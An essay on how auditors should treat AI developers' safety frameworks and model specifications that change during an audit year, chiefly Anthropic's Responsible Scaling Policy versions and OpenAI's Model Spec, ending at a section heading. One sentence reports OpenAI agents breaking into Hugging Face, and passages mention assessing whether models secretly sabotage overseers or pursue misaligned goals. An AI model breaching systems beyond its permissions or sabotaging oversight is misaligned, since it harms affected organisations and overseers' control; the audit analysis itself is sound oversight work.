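# Auditing AI developers when their safety commitments change during the audit period

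## Audit criteria written by the company under audit, and how often they change

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety rules for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a document that lists abilities the company would consider dangerous in a model, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the protections it intends to have in place once a model has those abilities. Outsiders and many employees cannot easily see whether the company follows its own document, and one remedy is an independent audit.

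An AI developer writes the safety rules it is audited against and can revise them during the audit period, whereas most audits apply rules written by someone outside the company, such as accounting standards or a statute. Five new versions of Anthropic's rules took effect between February and July 2026. Anyone auditing that year has to decide which version to apply, and the decision can change the result.

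### The parts of an audit

An audit has a subject matter (the conduct under examination), criteria (the rules the auditor judges it by), evidence, a period and a conclusion. Suppose an auditor asks whether Anthropic circulated its risk assessments among staff as widely as it had committed to. The subject matter is the circulation, and the criterion is the clause in which the company names who must receive the assessments. Distribution lists and access logs would be the evidence. The period might be calendar year 2026, and the conclusion would be that the company complied, that it did not, or that the auditor could not tell.

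*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four tiers of evidence. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, show what people do day to day, and technical sources range from system logs to the reviewer's own tests of the models. Deeper access supports firmer findings but raises the risk of a leak. When the rules have changed during the year, it also matters whether the evidence is dated, as an approval email is. An employee who describes in January how the team worked the previous March may be remembering a later rule.

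An audit can cover a span of time or a single day. An auditor who examines a company as of 31 December checks whether its safeguards and procedures were in place on that day, so only one version of the rules applies. But a company could ignore its rules in March, fix the problem by December and still get a clean result. An audit of the whole year would catch the lapse in March, but it has to account for every version of the rules in force that year.

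Both kinds of exercise appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety rules, now in version 3.4. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing its models and safeguards as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to assess whether it adhered to "this policy's main procedural commitments". This assessment covers a past period, but the clause does not specify the period or which version of the policy applies. "This policy" could mean the version containing the clause, or the policy as it stood on each day of the year.

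Homewood and colleagues also separate compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether the company did what its policy says. An adequacy review checks whether the policy, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough to keep the risks acceptable. A company that falls short of demanding rules can still be safer than one that follows lax rules to the letter. Anthropic's yearly review is a compliance review, which Anthropic expressly limits to procedure, excluding "substantive outcomes". Its arrangements for outside experts to comment on Risk Reports come closer to an adequacy review, since those experts assess the company's reasoning and the overall level of risk, and may recommend ways to reduce it.

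Changing criteria are mainly a problem for compliance reviews. If a company weakens a rule and then follows the weaker version, a reviewer checking compliance with the new text will find nothing wrong. An adequacy reviewer could object that the new rule is too weak, but only if someone has asked for an adequacy review.

Homewood and colleagues reserve "audit" for more formal checks, typically against legal obligations, and prefer "review" for checks against standards that an organisation sets itself. They report that Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had committed by 2025 to commissioning compliance reviews of their safety rules. The difficulty with changing criteria is the same whichever term is used.

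### Scaling policies and model specifications

A scaling policy, or safety framework, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. These policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a pause once a model reaches them.

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to maintaining what it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections for such models. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The protections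 also include controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Preparedness Framework. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of hardened systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation meant stronger safeguards.

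A model specification, unlike a scaling policy, describes how a developer wants its models to behave, such as what they should refuse or whose instructions should prevail in a conflict. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. An auditor checking compliance with a model specification needs evidence of what the model did, whereas much of the evidence for a scaling policy audit concerns what people did, such as whether they ran a test or approved a release. The two documents can also depend on each other. Anthropic's planned safeguards for models able to automate research include a system that searches the company's development logs for, among other things, training data at odds with the public constitution. A new constitution would change what that search looks for, even if the scaling policy kept the same version number.

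Neither kind of text is ready for an auditor to use, because phrases such as "significantly help" or "at least as robust as" leave much to judgement. Homewood and colleagues describe several ways to handle this. A reviewer can grade each commitment directly, which takes few resources and is easy to follow but leaves the result open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can turn each commitment into a list of controls, meaning specific measures that a reviewer can confirm exist. In their mock example, the objective of keeping a safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release becomes five yes-or-no items, including two designated monitors and a quarterly review of threats. A more elaborate method scores the maturity of each process on a five-level scale.

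Controls make compliance easier to test, but they add a second layer of criteria, which the company usually helps write too. They also go out of date quickly, because someone has to revise them whenever a new version of the policy changes a commitment. A reviewer who samples controls across the year therefore has to know which list applied at each point.

### The version record

The record of Anthropic's policy changes is unusually full. Its policy page links to past versions and, for most of the recent ones, to a redline, a copy with every change marked. The dates below are when each version took effect.

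| Version | In effect from | Days in force | Of which in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 | 54 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 | 37 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 | 27 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | 27 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 | 43 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 177 (to 31 December) | 177 |

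The last row assumes that no new version takes effect before the end of the year. The page, which Anthropic last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed 3.4 as the current version.

An audit of calendar 2026 would therefore involve six texts. The version in force at the end of the year covers slightly less than half of it. The four versions before 3.0 lasted 222 days on average, and the four from 3.0 to 3.3 lasted about 34. At that pace, the rules can change during a single piece of work. Version 3.4, for example, gives outside experts 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. A 30-day task that started on 28 April 2026 would have begun under version 3.1, run through the whole of 3.2 and finished under 3.3. The pace has since slowed, and version 3.4 has already lasted longer than any version since 2.2.

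The number of versions is a poor guide to how much changed. Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, while version 3.2 did little more than give the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, new powers over outside reviews and guarantee it regular briefings. Although there are six versions, the auditor will find that several consecutive ones agree on many commitments.

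The count also leaves out related documents. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for its safety work, has its own history of changes. Anthropic revised it on the day that version 3.1 of the policy took effect, because it had met two of the goals. Anthropic also takes on obligations in its Risk Reports. When a report describes a safeguard, the company undertakes either to keep following that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. An auditor who collected only the nine versions of the policy would miss some of what the company had promised.

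The other two developers changed their frameworks less often, at least through 2025. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued new versions in February and September 2025. Anthropic had four versions over the same years, so the three companies were not far apart until Anthropic changed its framework several times in 2026.

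Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the same day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and two weeks later it confirmed that Astra did. No new framework seems to have appeared by early December. If one takes effect before the year ends, an audit of OpenAI for 2026 will also have to deal with two versions of the framework, and the year's most consequential decision will fall under the older one.

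### The same conduct under two texts

The version of the policy an auditor applies can determine the finding. Until 7 July 2026, Anthropic had to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Since 8 July, version 3.4 has required it to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the cleared staff receive a copy with minimal redactions. If the company had given an unredacted report to 300 people on 1 July and a minimally redacted one to everyone else, an auditor would record a breach under version 3.3 but compliance under version 3.4.

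The change can also work against the company. Version 3.4 introduced a duty to disclose, at a high level, when the public copy of a Risk Report contains redactions. A report published in June with undisclosed redactions would have satisfied version 3.3 on this point but failed 3.4. This case is hypothetical too, since Anthropic notes that its previous report already met the new standard. An auditor who always used the latest version would therefore sometimes miss breaches of an earlier version and sometimes report a breach for conduct that was allowed at the time.

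When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late under version 1.0, which set a three-month interval. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, so the same evaluations would have been early under the new version.

The texts in force during 2026 differ more from one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. From version 3.0 on, the company separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do alone. Training a model capable of catastrophic harm with inadequate safeguards would have broken the commitment in force on 1 January, but might not break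 any in force on 31 December.

Developers have defensible reasons to write their own rules and keep revising them. Knowledge of what models can do and how to test them changes quickly, and the companies hold much of it. Anthropic dropped some detailed testing requirements in 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date, and it admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Holding a company for years to a test that its own researchers no longer trust would not obviously make anyone safer.

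Changes to the criteria can hurt whoever relies on the audit. Homewood and colleagues warn that when thresholds evolve through an unspecified process, it becomes unclear whether a model met one and whether the matching safeguard was due. They cite OpenAI's first framework, in which the company called its risk thresholds "speculative". They recommend that developers state in advance what sort of new information would lead to a change and who would be responsible for making it. Anthropic gives much of this responsibility to one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its safety policy. The officer proposes updates to the policy, oversees its implementation and makes judgement calls about what it means. The board must approve changes, but the person whose work an auditor would examine most closely still helps to write and interpret the criteria.

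Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, with entries for two revised thresholds and the new coverage dates. An auditor could start from that list, but would still have to match each of the year's decisions to the version of the policy in force at the time. For example, on 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to write a case about the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 2.2 was in force then and would be for two more weeks. An auditor who checked the determination against version 3.4 would find the name AI R&D-4 only in the changelog.

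## Which version of a scaling policy an audit should apply

When a scaling policy changes during an audit period, the auditor can judge each act by the version in force on the day it happened, or apply one version to the whole period: the version in force when the period began, the version in force when the auditor signs the report, or the strictest version that applied at any point. Judging each act by the version in force that day is the best default. It gives clear answers in most cases but is harder to apply when a company replaces its whole policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

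### A late test under each rule

Suppose a developer's policy requires it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, counted from the last test. An amendment that takes effect on 1 September extends the interval to six months. The developer tests on 31 December, the day before the audit year begins, and then on 31 March, 3 July and 31 December of the audit year. The auditor signs the report the following February, and the policy has not changed again.

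The March test was on time. The next was due by 30 June under the three-month rule, but the developer ran it on 3 July, three days late. The deadline for the last test, counted from that date, was 3 October under the old rule and 3 January under the new one.

| Test | Opening version | Version in force | Version at the report date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | On time | On time | On time |
| 3 July | 3 days late | 3 days late | On time |
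| 31 December | 89 days late | On time | On time |
| Breaches | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The strictest version in this case is also the one in force when the audit period began, so an auditor who applies it also finds two breaches. If the amendment had shortened the interval, the strictest version would be the amended one.

An auditor who applied the version in force at the report date would miss a real lapse. By 1 July the staff had missed a deadline, and an amendment adopted two months later could not change what they should have done in June. Applying the opening version would lead the auditor to report a lapse that did not occur. Under the policy in force in October, the next test was due in January, yet the auditor would report that the developer was almost three months late.

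In its one published self-review, Anthropic applied the version in force during the period under review. When it introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0 over the previous year. It had run evaluations late, and it had changed a test of model autonomy without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. In some tests it had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin that version 1.0 called for. The new version lengthened the interval between evaluations, settled the ambiguity about updates and dropped the fixed margin, so at least three of the four would not have counted as shortfalls under version 2.0.

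### The case for the version in force

The argument has three premises, each open to a serious objection: a duty binds the company while it is in force, the public relied on the text published at the time, and staff could follow only that text.

A scaling policy binds the company until the company changes it, even though the company wrote the policy and can repeal it. By setting itself a procedure for changing the rules, the company has given up the freedom to ignore them informally. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the board has to approve any change, and the company updates the public text before the change takes effect. A manager who skips a test has taken neither step, and so has not changed the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive may decide what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means, but that power does not let them replace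 a clear rule.

An auditor has to apply the exceptions that were in force on the day in question, along with the duties. Under version 1.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI. From version 2.0 on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

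A harder objection to the premise about reliance is that perhaps nobody was entitled to rely on Anthropic's policy, because the company has long said that it would revise it. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, makes a related point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stressing that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But a warning that the policy may change does not imply that the company may disregard the version currently in force.

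Some readers, though, relied on the policy staying the same. Suppose a researcher took a job in January because of a commitment to pause. The company kept the commitment until February, then repealed it. Applying the version in force does nothing for this researcher, and that is a fair objection to it. Applying the opening version would hold the company to the January text only until December, because the next year's audit would open with the weaker version. The researcher objects to the repeal, and an auditor can report the repeal without calling it a breach.

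Staff who draft an amendment know about it weeks before it takes effect. That doesn't excuse a team that skips an expensive test in late August because the six-month rule is a few days away, though skipping it may seem sensible. The board can still reject a draft, and if expecting a change were an excuse, a company could suspend any rule by circulating a proposal to weaken it. When the coming rule is stricter, staff can comply early, but they breach nothing by waiting.

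Staff and the public sometimes have different versions of a policy. Anthropic gave employees a revised policy on reporting noncompliance in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The delay mattered little because the revision gave employees more ways to report. If a company gave its staff a weaker version than the one on its website, the auditor should apply the published version, because only the company controls when it publishes.

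### Why not a single standard

Using the version in force at the start of the audit period lets the auditor settle the criteria before starting work, and a company gains nothing in that year's audit by weakening a rule halfway through. The version in force at the report date is the one readers can find on the company's website, and it may reflect a better understanding of the risks, so it is a natural starting point for reviewing whether present arrangements are adequate. It is dangerous to use for a compliance review, because a company that saw the auditor's draft findings in January could repeal a rule it had broken before the auditor signed in February.

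Applying the strictest version would deter weakening most strongly, but it would also deter improvement. A company that in November shortened its testing interval from six months to three would be in breach of the new rule for most of the year, so it would do better to wait until January. The auditor would also have to combine the strictest clauses into a composite policy that the company's board had never approved and its employees had never read.

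Sometimes no version of a clause is the strictest. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in version 3.3 and kept the new wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The new threshold covers more cases because the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19, but it seems to exclude others because the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

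### Conduct that spans a change

A company may train a model under one version of its policy and release it under the next, so the auditor should split the model's history into separate acts. Suppose Anthropic had a new model in January 2026 and released it in March. Under version 2.2, it had to check whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. One measure was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If the model was notably more capable, Anthropic had to assess it comprehensively and write a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the model was far enough from the thresholds. If they decided to release it, they would share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release.

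The March release would fall under version 3.0. If the model was significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how the model changed that report's analysis. The duty to provide a summary of the old-style report had ended by then, so omitting one would not be a breach. A proper release in March would not make up for a missing assessment in January.

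It can be hard to establish when each duty fell due. Under version 2.2, the assessment and the decision "should ideally be concluded within about a month" of the model becoming notably more capable. If that happened on 10 January, the month ended before version 3.0 took effect, but if it happened on 10 February, the month ended after version 3.0 had removed the duty. Even in the first case, it would be difficult to call a delay of only a week a breach, because of the words "ideally" and "about".

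A finding under one version of the policy does not always carry over to another. Under version 2.2, a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold once it could do the entire job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Version 3.0's threshold for automated research is much higher. A sound finding in January that a model fell short of the version 2.2 threshold would therefore suggest that it also fell short of the version 3.0 threshold, but a finding in March that a model fell short of the version 3.0 threshold would be little evidence that it fell short of the version 2.2 threshold.

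In the fictional testing example, the developer tested on 3 July, so its next test was due by 3 October, but the policy was amended before then. The auditor should follow any transitional terms in the amendment, such as a term applying it only to intervals that start after 1 September. Without such terms, the new deadline governs, because a developer breaches a deadline by letting it pass, and the old deadline no longer existed on 3 October. One could argue that the duty to test by 3 October became fixed in July, since anyone who read the policy then would have expected a test by that date. The auditor can note that the company extended a deadline that was already running.

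If the amendment had instead taken effect on 1 November, the test would have been overdue from 4 to 31 October. The auditor should report that 28-day breach, even though the amendment ended it.

Shortening a testing interval can create a deadline that has already passed. Suppose the interval went from six months to three on 1 November and the last test was on 3 July. Taken literally, the new rule made the next test due on 3 October, four weeks before the rule existed. It would be fairer to start the three months on 1 November, but that would move the deadline to 1 February, and the old rule already required a test by 3 January. A stricter rule should not give the company more time, so the test is due by 3 January.

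A company can also delete a continuing duty, such as a duty to keep a safeguard running. The duty applies every day, so the auditor checks compliance up to the day before the deletion and records when the duty ended. A company may also delete a recurring duty before it falls due. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year after first approving them. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025, so the first reapproval would have been due around May 2026, but version 3.0 had removed the requirement by then. An auditor therefore could not record a missed reapproval as a breach, although the duty to maintain the protections continued.

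The rule is least satisfying when a duty is triggered just before the company deletes it. If Anthropic had determined on 20 February 2026 that a model had crossed AI R&D-4, version 2.2 would have required it to write the case about misaligned goals, but Anthropic removed that requirement four days later. If version 2.2 allowed time to write the case, the auditor cannot say that the company was late. But a plain finding of compliance would be misleading, and it would be more accurate to record the duty as "triggered, unfinished, then withdrawn".

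### Promises made outside the policy

Companies also make promises in launch announcements, technical documents and essays, which have no version numbers and usually no change clause. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities. Such a report assesses the risk that a model will secretly undermine the people or systems relying on it. Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and it did not want to rely on subjective judgements alone. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, though it maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold.

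The policy required a written case only once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but Anthropic had promised a report whether or not that happened.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the Opus 4.5 promise, but the new Risk Reports cover part of what was promised. The August 2026 report, for example, has a long chapter on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. However, the promise compared new models with a fixed baseline, Opus 4.5. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between Risk Reports only in certain cases, such as when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. That baseline rises with each new model. A model that clearly exceeds Opus 4.5 but only slightly exceeds its immediate predecessor could therefore require a report under the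 promise but not under the policy.

A promise of this kind should stand until the company publicly withdraws or replaces it. The premises about duty and reliance apply to it as they do to the policy, since the company chose to make the promise and outsiders read it. Staff may overlook a promise in a launch document more easily than one in a policy, but the company can solve that by keeping a list of such promises. A new policy replaces the promise only if the company says so or the new text plainly covers the same subject. Here the new policy and the promise overlap only partly, so an auditor should report on them separately.

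The terms of the audit determine whether the auditor examines a promise made at a product launch. Anthropic's yearly third-party review covers the main procedural commitments of "this policy", which on an ordinary reading excludes such a promise.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to handle. Anthropic calls its contents public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one is not a breach. But Anthropic has promised to report whether it meets them, and an auditor can check whether it has kept that promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the wording of goals the company has completed or meaningfully changed, with the date it set each version. One goal, as worded on 19 February 2026, was to build by 1 January 2027 an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its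 bug bounty programme combined.

Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The company assessed the new method by comparing it with bounties aimed at its biological weapons filters. An auditor who had the archived February wording could ask how the company had covered chemical weapons, a question that might not arise without the archive.

Informal assurances from employees are poor audit criteria, because an employee in conversation cannot commit the company to something its board has not approved. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from April 2026, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Such remarks can still be evidence of how people inside the company understood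 an ambiguous clause at the time.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Applying the version in force is simple when an amendment changes a number, such as from three months to six. But version 3.0, the rewrite of 24 February 2026, changed the kind of commitment Anthropic made. Until then, if a model reached a given capability, the policy required Anthropic to have specified safeguards in place and to hold back until it did. Version 3.0 kept the safeguards that already existed. For more dangerous capabilities, it mostly replaced duties to reach a certain level of safety with duties to plan, assess and disclose.

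The additions were substantial, but they took effect on 24 February, so an auditor should not judge Anthropic's conduct in January against them. Anthropic had to publish its regular Risk Reports, including its reasoning about whether its models' benefits justified their risks. The reports had to cover certain models that it used only internally. It also had to maintain the Roadmap, and to obtain an outside review when a report on a "highly capable" model had significant redactions. If a decision to proceed relied heavily on the argument that competitors were creating similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve the report.

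Several older duties have nothing in version 3.0 to continue them.

| Duty in version 2.2 | Closest provision in version 3.0 | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training if a model needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | Delay development of "highly capable" models if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk | None outside those two scenarios |
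| Withdraw a released model or delete its weights if interim measures cannot adequately reduce the risk | No equivalent | None |
| At AI R&D-4, write a case that the company has reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels | Describe capabilities, monitoring and the level of risk in Risk Reports | Partial: Anthropic need not show that the risk is acceptable |
| At AI R&D-5, have at least ASL-4 security | Comparable security as a recommendation for the whole industry | None as a duty |
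| Notify a US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No equivalent | None |
| Assess models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with tests before or after release | No equivalent | None |
| Assess models comprehensively when they become notably more capable | Include evaluations in regular Risk Reports, and discuss significantly more capable models on release | Partial: the trigger differs |
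| Commission a yearly third-party review of procedure | The same | Full |

An auditor of calendar 2026 should test each discontinued duty only for the 54 days it was in force, and give the date on which it ended. The auditor should not combine each old duty with the most similar new one to produce a single result for the year, because a duty to stop is different from a duty to explain. If an auditor treated the Risk Reports as a continuation of the AI R&D-4 case, the result might be "complied throughout", even though from 24 February Anthropic could conclude that a risk was high, publish its reasons for going ahead, and satisfy the policy.

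Some of the old duties may never have been triggered in only 54 days. The duty to pause training in the table applied when ASL-3 security was missing, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. For such duties, "not triggered before withdrawal" is more informative than "complied". The AI R&D-4 threshold came closer to being triggered, because Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it and found the answer difficult. An auditor should examine that decision closely, even though the threshold was removed two weeks later.

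Version 2.2 included an escape clause that applied if a competitor went ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Anthropic did not claim to be using this clause when it announced version 3.0. Karnofsky also presents the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws, not as a response to high risk from current systems. An auditor therefore has no reason to treat the old duties as suspended before 24 February.

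### The arguments over the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot keep the overall risk low. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, it said, those developers would determine how fast the field moved, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

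Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the higher safeguards looked unattainable for a single company. Anthropic pointed out that RAND, a US research institute, had described its own top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". The company considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This would have been worse for an auditor in one respect, because the duties would have lost their content but kept their names, and a list of commitments would have shown no change.

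Karnofsky adds an argument about incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve the matching security in that time without pausing development or doing something similarly drastic. Williams and Freund note that a company facing a costly pause if it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it, so a strict commitment can make risk assessments less honest. Karnofsky also rejects the idea that loosening a policy is inherently dishonourable, and wants people to judge each change on its merits.

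Karnofsky concedes, however, that readers could easily have thought that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on what they took to be promises, some in deciding whether to support the company, and that breaking those promises makes future commitments by any laboratory harder to believe. He cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, dismissed a critic who doubted that the policy said when the company would pause, replying that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had only meant that it stated where the lines were, and had not claimed that they would never move.

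Not all critics think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and says the company was right to abandon it but should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he considers better than quietly breaking the commitment later or changing it just before a release.

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic's change but came to see it more positively. In their analysis, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind if it had to pause, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They prefer the last option. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer breaks a public commitment. They also fear that other companies will weaken their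 own rules without adding the same transparency.

The dispute continued into October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of grievances against Anthropic that month, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

Most of these arguments concern whether Anthropic should have changed its policy, which a compliance finding cannot settle. Conduct that would have violated version 2.2 on 20 February might not violate the policy in force in March. Critics may reasonably dislike that result, but an auditor who called the March conduct a breach of version 2.2 would be enforcing a text that Anthropic had publicly withdrawn. The finding would also obscure the more useful information that Anthropic had once forbidden the conduct and then stopped forbidding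 it.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly to being wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to know whether this pause will meet those conditions.

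Version 3.4 lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks best and requires a delay only in the two scenarios involving competitors. Unless one of those applied, an auditor should record the pause as voluntary. The pause would not count as compliance with the old duty to pause, which has been removed and had also covered training. If Anthropic resumes releases next month, the policy has no standard for judging whether it resumed too soon. Any conditions that Amodei publicly set for resuming would be a promise outside the policy, and an auditor could hold the company to them.

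## Which version of a model specification an audit should apply

Anthropic's employees can follow a new scaling policy from the day it takes effect. A model already in service has finished its training, so a new model specification doesn't change its behaviour until the company retrains the model, replaces it or alters its instructions. Applying the version in force on the day of each act therefore works better for judging a manager's decisions than a model's answers.

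An auditor can reasonably start by grading a model's responses against the specification that was public when the model produced them, because that is the text users could read. The auditor should then grade the same responses against the specification that was public when the company released the model. If the model does badly only under the newer text, the company has changed the specification without changing the model. If it does badly under both, the change in specification does not excuse the failure.

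A specification is also partly an aspiration. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec both a target and a description, and says it usually aims up to three months ahead. A skipped test can breach a scaling policy, but one bad answer among millions does not show that a company has abandoned its target, so auditors of model behaviour will usually report how often a model follows the specification.

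Some passages in a specification are promises about what the company itself will do. For example, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (instructions placed before a user's conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Staff can follow a new rule about system messages immediately, so for these promises the version in force on the day of the conduct applies without adjustment.

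### The published versions

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024, according to the Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe most of the later updates.

| Published | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft |
| 12 February 2025 | Second release, with a new structure |
| 12 September 2025 | A new top level of authority, and principles for agents that act in the world |
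| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Guidance on false premises and on the model's own limits |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values, with most style rules dropped |

The table covers updates that OpenAI announced. OpenAI also keeps a public archive of every version released since February 2025, which is safer for an auditor to use because OpenAI might not announce a small revision. An audit of calendar 2026 would involve three of these versions. The December version was current for 229 days and the August version for 72, which leaves 64 for the October version if OpenAI publishes nothing else that year.

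Anthropic's record is shorter. It published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). The January text still appears to be current. For many other models, an auditor would have had little to apply. In late 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for Google DeepMind's Gemini or Meta's Llama.

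Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its models fully follow the latest text. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published the October version, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it and said it was testing new training methods. In March, OpenAI had given four reasons for such gaps. Training may lag behind an update, or may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in unintended ways. Only the lag results from changes to the Spec, so the other three problems would remain if OpenAI never changed it again.

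*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly admits that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals. On its constitution page, Anthropic promises to be open about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. An auditor can check whether Anthropic has kept that promise even when Claude's behaviour is hard to grade.

### A change in each text

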